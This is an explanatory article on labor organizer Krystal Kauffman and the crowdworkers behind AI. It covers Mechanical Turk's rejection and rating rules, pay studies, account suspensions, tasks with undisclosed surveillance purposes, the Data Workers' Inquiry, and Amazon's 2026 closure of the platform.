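# Krystal Kauffman on the hidden crowdwork and data labor behind AI

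## Who Krystal Kauffman is and how Mechanical Turk works

Krystal Kauffman is a data worker, labor organizer and researcher who writes and speaks about the people whose paid work goes into artificial intelligence (AI). She earned her living for years on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace where companies and researchers paid people by the task, often a few cents at a time. She went on to lead Turkopticon, an advocacy group that MTurk workers run, and became a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She argues that AI systems depend on people who earn little, can lose even that pay without appeal, and rarely learn what their work is for.

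"Data work" means human labor that produces, labels, checks or filters the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. It includes content moderation, in which people review posts, images and videos and decide what a platform should remove. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined the related term "ghost work" for human labor hidden behind services that appear automated. The two overlap, but ghost work also covers tasks such as checking a driver's photograph for a ride-hailing app, even if no one trains a model on the result.

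To build software that finds bicycles in photographs, a developer first needs many photographs in which people have marked the bicycles. During training, a program compares the model's output with these marks and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The finished model therefore reflects the judgment of the people who marked the photographs, including their mistakes. For chatbots, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer.

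### From political campaigns to Mechanical Turk

Kauffman spent a decade as a community organizer on political and issue campaigns before she did any research, according to DAIR's profile page *Krystal Kauffman*. She also studied geology at Lake Superior State University, according to the speaker's note for MozFest's *Uniting the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Behind AI* (2023). In 2015 an illness left her needing to work from home, when few employers offered that. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she came to rely on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job.

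Amazon and its supporters have argued that Mechanical Turk was never meant to be a full-time job, and others have said that workers chose to accept low pay. Kauffman answers that she "had no meaningful choice", and that single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities were in a similar position. Two of her fellow organizers tell similar stories. Sherry Stanley had no transport in a part of rural West Virginia where the coal mines were closing, and Krista Pawloski turned to the platform full time in 2012 after losing her job, while caring for a son with special needs. Organizers are not a random sample of workers, but a survey by the International Labour Organization also found that most Mechanical Turk workers used the money for necessities. Lilly Irani, a co-founder of Turkopticon who teaches at the University of California San Diego, cites that survey in her history of the group,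 *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025), and contrasts it with early industry claims that people did the work for spare change.

### One task, from posting to payment

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Customers could send out work that computers did badly and get the answers back through software, much as if a program had produced them.

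Amazon called a unit of work a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. The customer who posted it was the "requester", and workers often called themselves Turkers. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* list identifying objects in a photo or video and transcribing audio as typical tasks; Irani adds digitizing receipts and sorting data into categories for machine learning. University researchers also used the platform to run surveys, so not every HIT was data work in the strict sense.

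A requester who wanted people to label photographs wrote the instructions, set the price and the time allowed, and could limit the task to workers with particular qualifications. Most requesters paid the workers' rewards and Amazon's fees in advance. A worker who qualified saw the HIT in a list and accepted it, which started a timer. If the time ran out, the HIT became available to other workers. If each HIT paid five cents, a worker had to complete 150 an hour to earn $7.50, or one every 24 seconds, without stopping to look for the next batch.

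Once the worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. Approval released the payment to the worker's earnings balance. Workers in the United States could then transfer the money to a bank account or an Amazon gift card. Workers elsewhere could take gift cards, but only some could use a US bank account. New workers had to wait at least ten days after submitting their first HIT before withdrawing anything.

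When a requester rejected a worker's answer, the worker was not paid. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, the contract that workers and requesters both accepted, required "good cause" for a rejection, but Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes. A worker who disagreed could write to the requester, but doing so disclosed the worker's name and email address. The agreement also gave the requester ownership of the work as soon as the worker performed it, so a requester could keep a rejected answer without paying for it.

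A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, the share of submitted tasks that requesters had approved. Requesters used this rating to decide who could take their HITs, so a worker who wasn't paid for one task could also lose access to future ones. The damage was greatest in what workers call a mass rejection, when a requester refuses to pay for all or most of the tasks in a batch.

### What contractor status removes

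The participation agreement classified every worker as an independent contractor rather than an employee of Amazon or the requester. Workers had no claim to the vacation pay, sick leave, health insurance or retirement plans that either might give its employees, and they could not recover workers' compensation after an injury. They also had no minimum wage because, as Irani explains, US law sets none for independent contractors. Workers supplied their own computers and internet connections.

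Contractor status also makes it harder for workers to bargain for better terms. US antitrust law treats independent contractors like separate companies, so workers who agree on a common rate risk being accused of price fixing. Irani contrasts this with last century's dockworkers, who ran hiring halls that shared out the work and helped set its price.

Whether the label fits is debatable. Amazon described the site as a "venue" and said it had no control over what requesters paid. Workers chose their own tasks and hours, and might work for many requesters in a day. But they could not negotiate the price of a HIT, and many depended heavily on this one platform. Amazon also did more than provide a venue. It capped the number of HITs a worker could do each day and used statistical models to select "Master" workers, who got access to extra tasks.

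Several legal scholars believe employment law should protect crowdworkers. But Irani thinks a claim by Mechanical Turk workers would be more complicated than one by Uber drivers, because work on Mechanical Turk comes from so many requesters. Workers could argue that Amazon and the requester are joint employers, but such a case could take years, and most workers need their next payment sooner.

### Turkopticon, from browser tool to workers' organization

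Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon as they were entering graduate school. Irani had spent four years as a user experience designer at Google, where she met data workers and disagreed with how the company treated them. She dates the project to 2009, while Kauffman's history of the group gives 2008. In their original paper, *Turkopticon*, Irani and Silberman argued that systems like Mechanical Turk rely on workers being invisible to the people who use their labor.

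Requesters could see a worker's approval rating, but workers had no comparable record of requesters until their tool, Turkopticon, let workers write one. According to Turkopticon, a small script in the worker's browser placed a button next to each requester's name on Amazon's own pages and highlighted requesters whom other workers had reviewed. A worker could then check whether a requester paid fairly before accepting a HIT. At its peak, 20,000 workers a month used the tool.

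A review could steer workers away from a bad requester, but it could not recover lost pay or repair an approval rating, and the reviews did not change Amazon's rules. One of the founders told the German metalworkers' union IG Metall that they had hoped an outside rating system might prompt Amazon to build its own. Instead, Amazon executives said that "the community handles the problems". Irani came to believe that the company had in effect outsourced the repair work to volunteers, who were burning out. The reviews also had not led workers to organize on their own.

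By 2019 the founders were asking whether to close the tool or hand it over. Turkopticon (2019) put that choice to its users in July, when it advertised for a community facilitator. Irani had found grant money, and the project invited all its contributors, past and present, to a series of workshops. Forty workers took part. They and the founders decided to spend the money on training Turkers to organize, and a core committee formed with workers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela. Only Turkers could vote on key decisions.

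Handing the software over to the workers proved harder than handing over decision-making. Irani recruited two workers to learn web programming, but the code depended on layers of technology that take years to master. An attempt to rebuild the tool with off-the-shelf publishing software also failed. In the end, volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of technology employees, maintained the code under the workers' direction.

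Kauffman joined as an organizer at the beginning of 2020, soon after this change. Stanley was the first worker to serve as lead organizer and still held the post in 2021, when Turkopticon's *Tech Workers in Solidarity with Turkers* gave her that title. Kauffman was co-chair by 2023, and Irani names her as Stanley's successor. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Krystal Kauffman*, a page about her stay at the Berlin research institute from January 15 to February 28, 2025, describes her as "the lead organizer". By August of that year, DAIR's profile called her the "former lead organizer", so she most likely stepped down between those dates.

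Much of the job was casework. Organizers helped workers whose accounts Amazon had suspended by mistake, explained new tax forms, and held online forums that Turkers could join between tasks. They sent Amazon a weekly report on requesters with low approval ratings and met its staff to propose changes. In a 2020 survey, workers told the group that mass rejections were unfair and had to stop, and ending them became its main campaign. Most of what is known about this work comes from people who did it, including Irani, who helped organize the committee and draws largely on its newsletters and blog. She concedes that the campaigns have not won their demands.

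The Capacitor Collective's *Notes Toward a Digital Workers' Inquiry* (2025), a book about research by and with workers, includes an interview from these years between Irani and "Krystal K and Phil" of Turkopticon. Krystal K is almost certainly Kauffman, given the first name, the organization and Irani's account of her role there. *Building Epistemic Capacity*, Dee's (2026) review of the book, quotes one of the two, without saying which, objecting to researchers who portray Turkers as "poor, impoverished, and unskilled workers who make $2–$3 per hour". The organizers had concluded that a browser plugin for tracking wages was producing estimates that were too low, and their own survey suggested that mass rejections were the more pressing complaint. Kauffman still describes the work as typically underpaid; the objection is to portraying Turkers as helpless and to outsiders deciding which problem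 matters most.

In May 2024, Kauffman announced in *Breaking News* that Turkopticon would extend its work to all data workers because Mechanical Turk was no longer "the only player in the game". The campaign against mass rejections would continue.

### DAIR and the OpEd Project

*Data Workers, In Their Own Voices* (Rand and Hendrix, 2024) describes DAIR's AI research as rooted in affected communities and independent of the technology industry. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the institute after Google fired her, according to Dee, for publishing a critique of large language models.

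Kauffman was working with DAIR by mid-2024, when it launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces. She also co-wrote a paper on the project's method with Miceli, Dinika and colleagues. In June 2026 her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Krystal Kauffman*, listed her as a research fellow at DAIR. It also gave her a Public Voices fellowship, on technology in the public interest, from the OpEd Project, an organization that helps people write for a general audience. In her September 2026 article she writes about the DAIR research in the past tense, though DAIR's profile still lists her as a fellow.

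### The closure of Mechanical Turk in 2026

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026. On August 25 news broke that the whole marketplace would close permanently on September 30. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers saw the banner announcing this, and most of those she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed workers on August 27. Requesters had until October 30 to approve work and pay bonuses, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026), and transaction records are to remain available until January 28, 2027.

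It is unclear how many people lost income. Amazon's documentation lists more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that this count is not recent and that Amazon has not disclosed how many were still active. Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond an internal "assessment". Pawloski, speaking for Turkopticon, said the platform had been in decline for years as Amazon invested less in it and many Turkers left for competitors. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models, and some of that work requires expert knowledge and pays well above the few cents of a typical HIT.

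## How workers lose pay and access to work

Kauffman's main example of a mass rejection dates from August 2022 and involves a company called AI Insights. In 2023, she and Adrienne Williams described it in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, and she gave a fuller account in Turkopticon's *Newsletter 27*.

### The AI Insights rejections

By 2022 Amazon showed workers the share of submissions each requester had approved. AI Insights had run one batch about a month earlier and accepted the work, so its approval rate was 99%. On August 19 it posted two more batches, totaling over 70,000 HITs that paid one cent each. Summer was a slow season because universities posted fewer studies. The tasks took only a click or two, and some workers did hundreds.

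AI Insights rejected every submission shortly after it arrived, without explanation, and kept the answers. According to Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, the company's approval rate had fallen from 99% to 5% by the next day, too late to warn anyone who had relied on the earlier figure.

The 70,000 tasks were worth a cent each, or $700 in total across everyone who took part. One worker who had lost $1.31 told Turkopticon that the company could keep the money: "It's the impact on my rating that's hurting the most." Another worker had joined Mechanical Turk that day.

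Workers emailed AI Insights and got no reply. Some also got no answer from Amazon, including one who wrote three times in August. Amazon told others that it did not "get involved in disputes between workers and requesters". According to Kauffman, several Amazon representatives privately told Turkopticon that the rejections were unfair and that AI Insights had refused the work because of a coding error in its own task. One asked whether the organizers knew what name the company was now using. Kauffman and Williams write that it had come back under a new one. Workers had to verify their identities, but requesters could remain anonymous to them, so only requesters could escape a bad record.

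According to Amazon's guide for requesters, no one could reverse a rejection after 30 days. Yet more than 40 days after the event, some workers found their rejections overturned, and the company's approval figure rose from 5% to 9%, which would be roughly 3,000 tasks. Turkopticon asked affected workers to fill in a form, and its *Amazon, we need some answers* reports 35 replies covering 3,639 submissions. Four of the 35 workers had received reversals, 121 in all. Some of those affected had complained and some had not, but complaining had no visible link to who got a reversal.

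The reversals stopped on the day they began, and Turkopticon did not learn whether Amazon or AI Insights had made them. The group kept asking Amazon to overturn the rest. At a meeting in March 2023, an engineer promised to look into a possible solution, but Amazon later said it was "not able to make any retroactive changes". Kauffman found this hard to accept because someone had already made such changes after the deadline.

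### How many approvals it takes to repair a rating

A worker with *A* approvals and *r* rejections has an approval rating of *A* / (*A* + *r*). To reach 99%, the worker needs at least 99 approvals for each rejection, however little the rejected task paid.

Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), a report by Mechanical Turk workers and academic collaborators that lists Kauffman as its contact, includes an account from a worker whose approval rating fell to 96% after one requester rejected their work 57 times. With 57 rejections, a worker needs 5,643 approvals to get back to 99%. A 96% rating implies that the worker already had about 1,370, so they needed some 4,300 more. The worker put the number at "5k", which is close, given that 96% is rounded and the worker may have had other rejections.

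The effect of 57 rejections depends heavily on how much work a person has already done. The figures below assume no earlier rejections.

| Approved tasks before | Rating after 57 rejections | Further approvals needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 77.8% | 5,443 |
| 1,368 | 96.0% | 4,275 |
| 5,643 | 99.0% | 0 |
| 200,000 | 99.97% | 0 |

New workers are the most vulnerable to rejections. The report quotes one who had eight tasks rejected within a day or so of joining and expected to need "7k or 8k" approvals to reach 99%, though the formula gives 792. Turkopticon altered the quotation to protect the worker's identity, which may explain the mismatch. A worker with 70 or 80 rejections would need about 7,000 or 8,000 approvals. Even 792 is a lot for someone many requesters won't accept, and the report describes workers taking the worst-paid tasks just to raise their ratings.

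In its petition *END THE HARM OF MASS REJECTIONS*, Turkopticon asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could affect a worker's rating when a requester rejected everything, and suggested ten a day. Requesters could still have refused to pay for the rest. If the 57 rejections had come on one day, the worker with 1,368 approvals would have stayed at 99.3%. The limit would not have helped the newcomer with eight. Organizers met Amazon staff over three years, and to the last meeting they brought a worker whose rating had fallen too low for her to continue on the platform. Amazon did not adopt the proposal.

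### How common rejection was

Turkopticon gathered its cases from workers who had problems, and those who had none were less likely to write in. The cases can show that Amazon's rules permitted mass rejection and how the company responded when workers complained, but not what share of workers mass rejection affected.

*Taking a HIT* (2016), by McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, has a similar limit. It analyzed 1,092 comments from 391 Turkers in the United States. Rejection came up in 437 of the comments, but the researchers had asked people to comment on Amazon's participation agreement, including its clauses on rejection. The comments are more useful for showing why workers lost pay. One worker wasn't paid because the survey gave out a completion code that the requester then called old. Another submitted the task too early by pressing the enter key, and a third was marked as failing a check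 on a translation section that the survey did not contain.

The largest set of measurements comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), by Hara, Adams and colleagues. They used a browser plugin that 2,676 workers had chosen to install to record 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The plugin captured the requester's decision for only about 30% of the tasks they analyzed. Requesters had rejected 6,306 of those, or 0.6%.

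That is a low rate, but a worker whose tasks were rejected at exactly that rate would have had a rating of 99.4%, only just above the 99% line. An average is also a poor guide to rare mass rejections. In one episode, AI Insights rejected more than eleven times as many tasks as the plugin recorded as rejected in over two years. Hara and colleagues add that workers may have kept the rate down by returning tasks they thought might be rejected, losing the time they had already spent on them.

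Kauffman and Williams write that most requesters turned away workers with approval ratings below 99%. The plugin data can only partly check this. About 38% of the logged tasks required a minimum approval rating, but the data don't include the level. They also cover only tasks that these workers took, so people with low ratings may have been shut out of a larger share of tasks. The typical submitted task took 41 seconds. At that pace, the 4,275 approvals in the table amount to about 49 hours of work.

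### Why requesters wanted the power to reject

A requester who posts thousands of tasks can't read all the answers that strangers send back. If payment were automatic, someone could run a script that submitted random answers and collect the money. In *Algorithms of Suspicion*, Irani (2026) describes two common defenses. Requesters mix in questions whose answers they already know, or they give the same item to several workers and accept the most common response. Both methods require them to pay for extra answers.

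Both methods can also penalize careful people. The worker with 57 rejections had asked the requester whether to label a tiger that was recognizable but blurry, and got no reply. In 2018 academic requesters began to fear that bots were filling in their surveys. CloudResearch, a firm that helps researchers recruit participants online, tested the suspicious accounts and concluded that they belonged to people, often in South Asia. These people did poorly on some questions but better than Americans on questions suited to their own cultural knowledge.

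Workers didn't want to abolish rejection. They acknowledged in the petition that some people submit bad work, and several participants in McInnis and colleagues' study called rejection fair when someone had ignored the instructions. In guidance quoted by Turkopticon, Amazon advised requesters to reject people who were "clearly putting in no effort" and said it was inappropriate to punish mistakes caused by unclear instructions. But no one checked whether requesters followed the advice. Turkopticon pointed to another crowdwork platform that let workers appeal to its staff if a requester didn't reply within a week.

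Amazon had a practical reason to avoid judging disputes, since reviewing one over a cent costs far more than the cent. That reason is weaker for mass rejections. Amazon could see in its own figures when a worker's rating fell from 99% to 5% overnight, and it could have held back the effect on ratings without reading the answers. Honest requesters also stood to gain from such protection, because wary workers would do only two or three tasks from an unfamiliar batch and then wait to see if the requester paid.

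### Masters, gift cards and outdated records

*Managed by code* describes other ways workers lost access to tasks or to their earnings. In most of them, ordinary software rules caused the loss, rather than anything resembling modern AI.

Workers could not apply for the "Masters" qualification, which gave access to extra tasks, and Amazon did not publish the criteria. Requesters could restrict a task to Masters for a higher fee, and Irani reports that the website selected this option by default. Masters did not earn more per task. Many people with tens of thousands of approved tasks never received the title, and Turkopticon had heard of no new Masters since 2019. A 2011 Amazon patent describes scoring workers on accuracy, error rate and speed. Amazon may have selected Masters this way, but the patent does not establish that it did. Irani objects that scoring speed would count against people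 with disabilities or those looking after children while they worked.

The report argues that the Masters qualification shut out many good workers. The plugin data suggest a smaller effect, since only about 1% of recorded tasks required it. Those tasks paid a median of $4.03 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all tasks. But few plugin users may have been Masters, in which case the logs would miss much of the restricted work.

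Some workers outside the United States can be paid only in Amazon gift cards. *Managed by code* compares this to company scrip, the tokens that some employers once issued for use in their own stores. One worker had waited since about 2015 for permission to transfer money to a US bank account, despite having more than 210,000 approved tasks and a 99.9% rating. To get cash, the worker looked for relatives and friends who wanted something from Amazon, bought it with the gift-card balance and had them pay the worker back.

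Amazon also blocked workers from updating their location or gender. Requesters used both to choose study participants, and workers understood the block as a way to stop people from altering their profiles to qualify. A worker who had moved from Virginia to California was still listed in Virginia 16 months later. Workers who had changed gender could not qualify for studies under their current gender. An outdated address could also make an account look suspicious when its owner logged in from somewhere else.

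### Suspended accounts

A suspended worker lost access to new tasks and to any earnings still held in the account. *Managed by code* describes a woman whom Amazon's software flagged because she and her son were both working on Mechanical Turk over the same home wifi. She appealed but got no response until Turkopticon raised the matter with Amazon, which then admitted a mistake. She had been locked out for two weeks by then. Irani says Amazon compensated her with a $10 gift card.

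Amazon said that two accounts on one connection might belong to one person taking the same study twice, which would spoil the results. Repeat participation is a real problem for researchers, but a shared connection is weak evidence of it, because family members and people in libraries and cafés often share one. Kauffman calls such mechanisms "archaic". Irani thinks Amazon had little incentive to be careful because Mechanical Turk had more willing workers than it needed, whereas wrongly blocking a shopper would lose Amazon a sale.

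Writing for the magazine In These Times in 2026, Pawloski reports in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that Turkopticon helped more than 1,000 workers overturn mistaken suspensions "over the past few years", so the wifi case was not isolated. The error rate is unknown because neither the total number of suspensions nor the number that were justified is public.

### What Turkers earned

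Wage measurements support Kauffman's view that the work was underpaid, though they differ on how badly. Hara and colleagues found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4% of the workers averaged more than the US federal minimum of $7.25.

The exact figure depends on how the researchers counted time. Dividing a worker's rewards by the time between accepting and submitting each task gives a median of $1.77. That method understates the pay of people who accept several tasks at once and do them in turn. Counting overlapping time only once raises the median to $2.11, and also counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks lowers it to $1.99.

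Workers were not paid for much of the time in the logs. They spent 45,778 of 143,981 recorded hours, nearly a third, on tasks that they accepted and later returned unfinished. They lost about 4,600 more hours in the short gaps between tasks, and only 240 on work that requesters rejected. The figure for returned tasks is probably too high. Half of them lasted less than 29 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a small number of very long ones make up most of the total. People had probably opened some of those and forgotten them. But the logs also leave out some unpaid time, because the plugin method missed searches that lasted more than a minute.

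Half of the workers in the sample had also logged little more than six hours, and a person who tried the site for one afternoon counts as much in the median as someone who worked full time. This gives some support to the Turkopticon organizers' complaint that such estimates are too low, but it does not prove that experienced workers did well. Half of the 111 people who averaged more than the minimum wage had completed 12 tasks or fewer.

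Surveys that ask workers what they earn tend to give higher figures. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Penn Engineering's *Machine Learning Researchers Try to Improve Working Conditions for Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, 52% of Turkers reported making less than $5 an hour. If the median had been $2, far more than half should have reported making less than $5. When workers estimate their pay, they may leave out time spent searching for tasks or working on ones they abandoned. Those who answer a survey may also differ from those who install a plugin.

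Pay looks even higher when averaged across requesters. The mean was $11.58 an hour in Hara and colleagues' data, but a few low-paying requesters posted a very large share of the work, including one with more than 400,000 tasks. Pay also varied by task. Surveys paid a median of $4.88 an hour, while copying text from images, which is closer to the data work behind AI, paid a median of $1.13.

These logs are now almost ten years old, so the $1.77 figure is better read as a historical estimate than as a current wage. People have kept citing it, for instance in a letter that UCLA Anderson Review describes.

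Kauffman's rule of thumb is "10 cents a minute", or $6 an hour, according to the notes to a podcast interview, The People's AI's *The Invisible (and Underpaid) Data Workers Behind the "Magic" of AI*. The notes do not explain the rule, but a blog post from the year she started on the platform, Weird Things' *how scientists helped create a digital labor union* (2015), gives the same amount as the least that well-qualified Turkers could afford to accept. She most likely means a minimum for choosing tasks rather than an average wage. On that reading, a one-cent task is worth taking if it needs no more than six seconds, which helps explain why the one-click tasks from AI Insights went so quickly. A worker who earned exactly this minimum while doing tasks, but spent a fifth of her time looking for them, would have made $4.80 an hour.

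### Pay for US data workers in 2025

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) has more recent figures from a different part of the industry. For the report, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organizes staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. Many people in these jobs work for technology companies through layers of contractors. Respondents reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

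Workers commonly complained about waiting for tasks. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. For someone earning the median wage and working the median hours, three unpaid hours a week would reduce effective hourly pay to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76.

These workers earned several times as much as those in the Mechanical Turk logs, even allowing for inflation. Their pay fits Kauffman and Williams's statement that US data workers "typically make little above minimum wage" better than the $2 figure does. The sample is small, and a union with a stake in the findings helped run the survey, so its percentages may not hold for data workers across the country. Despite their higher hourly pay, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

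## Disturbing content, undisclosed purposes and research by workers

Kauffman has two further complaints about data work that better pay would not resolve. Workers come across disturbing material without warning, and they contribute to projects they might have refused if they had been told the purpose.

### Hate speech and images of suicide

One of Kauffman's jobs on Mechanical Turk was to label hate speech, which meant reading racist and homophobic content all day. In an essay for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, she recalls that the researcher who posted this work checked in with her often, reminded her to take breaks and sent the workers videos of cute animals.

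Another requester asked her to annotate images that turned out to be realistic depictions of suicide. The task carried no warning, and when she suggested adding one, the requester sent a brief apology. She and Williams wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that nobody offered her counseling or even the number of a suicide hotline. She says the images have stayed with her.

A single sentence in the instructions would have let her skip the second task. Including it was up to the requester, just as the breaks and the animal videos were up to one considerate researcher. Kauffman describes graphic images as rare in her work. It is hard to say how often other workers saw them because, according to *Locating Risk* (2025), crowdwork platforms typically do not disclose how many such tasks they host.

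### Border crossings in an unnamed desert

Kauffman had studied geology and was pleased when a requester called GeoHIVE began posting satellite and aerial images. From late 2016 she marked nesting cranes, whales and Galapagos tortoises. One day, as Kauffman (2026) recounts in *Done Data Work?*, the task was to mark border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and single tire tracks in sandy ground with low shrubs. GeoHIVE did not name the place or explain why it wanted the tracks marked. A set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents.

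She finished a few sets and stopped. She had tried to tell herself that someone wanted to bring these people food and water or find out where roads were needed, but she suspected the labels would help catch them.

She and other workers then looked into the requester. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, now called Vantor. The company had contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense dating from 2019 and 2020. Another deal in 2022 covered nine government agencies and was worth $202 million.

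These contracts make her suspicion reasonable, but they do not show who ordered the border task. The same requester had also paid people to count wildlife. Kauffman still does not know what happened to her labels. They may have trained an AI system, as she and Williams assumed, or gone straight to a human analyst.

A content warning would not have helped her with GeoHIVE, because looking at tire tracks in sand harms no one. She needed to know what the labels were for. The suicide images may have been labeled for a purpose she would have supported, such as a filter to keep them off a website, but they would have upset her just as much.

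Not knowing the client also makes it harder to complain about harmful content. At the launch event that Rand and Hendrix recorded, Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan who labeled toxic text for OpenAI, said he hardly ever knew who the client was. He and his colleagues therefore could not hold clients accountable for violating their rights.

### How the purpose gets lost

A requester on Mechanical Turk could use any name and email address. Kauffman recalled 26 accounts with the same name. Google was fairly open about its identity, and workers could sometimes guess a client from the task, for instance when they had to read out questions for Alexa or Siri. Other tasks, such as one that required a picture of the worker's foot, gave no clue about the client.

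Other platforms can be just as secretive. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*, they commonly give a project a nickname or a brief description without naming the final client. Workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task, so they cannot discuss the work with people outside the platform.

Subcontracting adds distance between the client and the worker. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced one such chain in the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). Appen, an Australian company that says it has a workforce of a million, held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Some were subcontracts, which put another firm between Appen and the military. Appen relied on gig workers to produce its language data in small pieces.

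One of them, a Somali refugee whom the reporters call Ismail, worked from the Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya. He transcribed recordings, each about two minutes long, of people in situations such as being in a market or worrying about security in the city. The platform hid even the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for. A former manager of Somali teams knew that some clients were military agencies, but he did not always know why they wanted the data.

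Appen also built a catalog of datasets and sold them to companies developing language software. No one could have told the workers on these datasets everything their work would be used for, because some buyers might come years later. In this case, more openness by the requester would only partly solve the problem Kauffman raises.

Splitting up the work can hide its purpose even when workers can see what is in the pictures. *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes workers in East Africa and South Asia who drew rectangles around people in security-camera footage. Their labels fed facial recognition systems that helped suppress dissent in Russia. Labeling footage to count a shop's customers would have looked much the same to them.

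Kauffman writes that the Appen investigation revealed "countless underpaid workers" who had unknowingly worked for the US military and contributed to surveillance of places such as Palestine and Venezuela. The article's headline is about as strong, but its text is more cautious. Partly because of secrecy, the reporters could not link Ismail's recordings to a defense contract or establish whether the Air Force used Appen's data to process what its spy planes intercepted. One military unit answered their records request with 720 blacked-out pages.

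### Her position and that of workers elsewhere

In the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung essay, Kauffman calls herself privileged because she has more work, and better-paid work, than data workers in much of Africa and Latin America. The researcher who posted the hate speech task urged her to take breaks, while content moderators in Kenya had to fight for a few minutes' rest. Two of the reports she proofread for the Data Workers' Inquiry describe sexual assaults on women in Kenya's outsourcing industry. The women were told to keep quiet and that the company would handle the matter internally. One of them worked each day alongside the man who had raped her.

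Even on Mechanical Turk, a worker's location made a large difference. Kauffman (2021) reports in *What I Have Learned From International Turkers* that one worker outside the United States got 70% of their work from a single requester. Others said they relied on the same three or four requesters. Some requesters who wanted English speakers limited their tasks to the United States because they did not understand Amazon's qualification system or did not want to pay for a more precise filter.

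Some American Turkers blamed workers abroad for keeping pay low by accepting bad tasks. Kauffman asks how anyone could tell a person supporting a family to give up 70% of their income. Workers who depend this heavily on the platform also lose income they need when they refuse a task on moral grounds. Kauffman could stop working for GeoHIVE because she had other requesters.

Kauffman says moderators in Nairobi had no say over the content they reviewed, and that some were migrants whose visas depended on the job. They had less freedom than Turkers to choose their work, but they worked in an office, for an employer who could provide breaks and trained counselors. A Turker who opened a disturbing image at home could write only to the requester.

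### How the Data Workers' Inquiry works

Most of what Kauffman knows about conditions abroad comes from other workers, including those she has advised since joining the Data Workers' Inquiry in 2024. The project adapts an idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 wrote 100 questions for French workers about their jobs and lives. He believed only they could fully describe their conditions, and he hoped answering would help them organize.

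*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, a 2025 paper Kauffman co-wrote with Miceli, Dinika and others, describes the project's method. The organizing team recruited people it knew from years of collaboration. Recruits had to be data workers, on a platform or at an outsourcing company, and already involved in organizing in some way. The team preferred people with organizing experience partly because they had the knowledge and contacts to deal with the risks.

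These "community researchers" earned €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months, or €1,750 to €2,450 each. The rate matched the pay of an entry-level academic researcher in Germany and was the most the team could afford. Each inquiry had its own budget, which the worker managed and could spend on travel, an illustrator or payments to interviewees.

The workers chose their own questions and put them to their colleagues in interviews, surveys or group discussions. They also chose the formats, which include written reports, comics, podcasts and animated films. They own what they made, and anyone may reuse it with credit. The team hoped that journalists would quote these works instead of asking workers to relive their experiences in another interview.

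The core researchers trained the workers in research methods and advised them one to one. Kauffman helped them choose an audience and a format, proofread their drafts and prepared some of them to speak in public. She once read two of the reports in one evening to save time and found them so distressing that she now limits how much of this material she takes in each day. Her colleague Adio Dinika had nightmares after interviewing workers in Nairobi. The project offers the workers a trauma therapist.

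The main legal risk is breaking an NDA, since many workers had promised their employers not to talk about the job. Workers decide whether to use their real names and how much risk to take, and a local lawyer checks each piece before publication. The team can also blur faces and distort voices. These precautions reduce the danger but don't remove it, and Kauffman says some people risked their jobs or a lawsuit by breaking an NDA.

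### What the workers found

Three content moderators in Germany worked for Telus Digital, an outsourcing company that reviews Facebook and Instagram posts for Meta. They adapted Marx's questions and used them to interview colleagues for a podcast about poor pay, mentally taxing work and a lack of support. Despite strict NDAs, the three decided to name both companies. They used pseudonyms, and they spoke German because their accents in English might have given them away. Their union offered no legal protection, which they mentioned in the podcast. They later wrote their demands in a letter, which the project's lead researcher, Milagros Miceli, read aloud at a European Parliament hearing.

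Botlhokwa Ranta had moderated Meta content in Nairobi for Sama, another outsourcing company. She interviewed other women who had worked there and made a zine about gender-based violence and how work visas left migrants dependent on their employer. Revisiting these stories retraumatized her, and the team then brought in the therapist. She also learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers could not afford to go home. She and the organizers set up a fund that paid for passports and tickets for 11 women.

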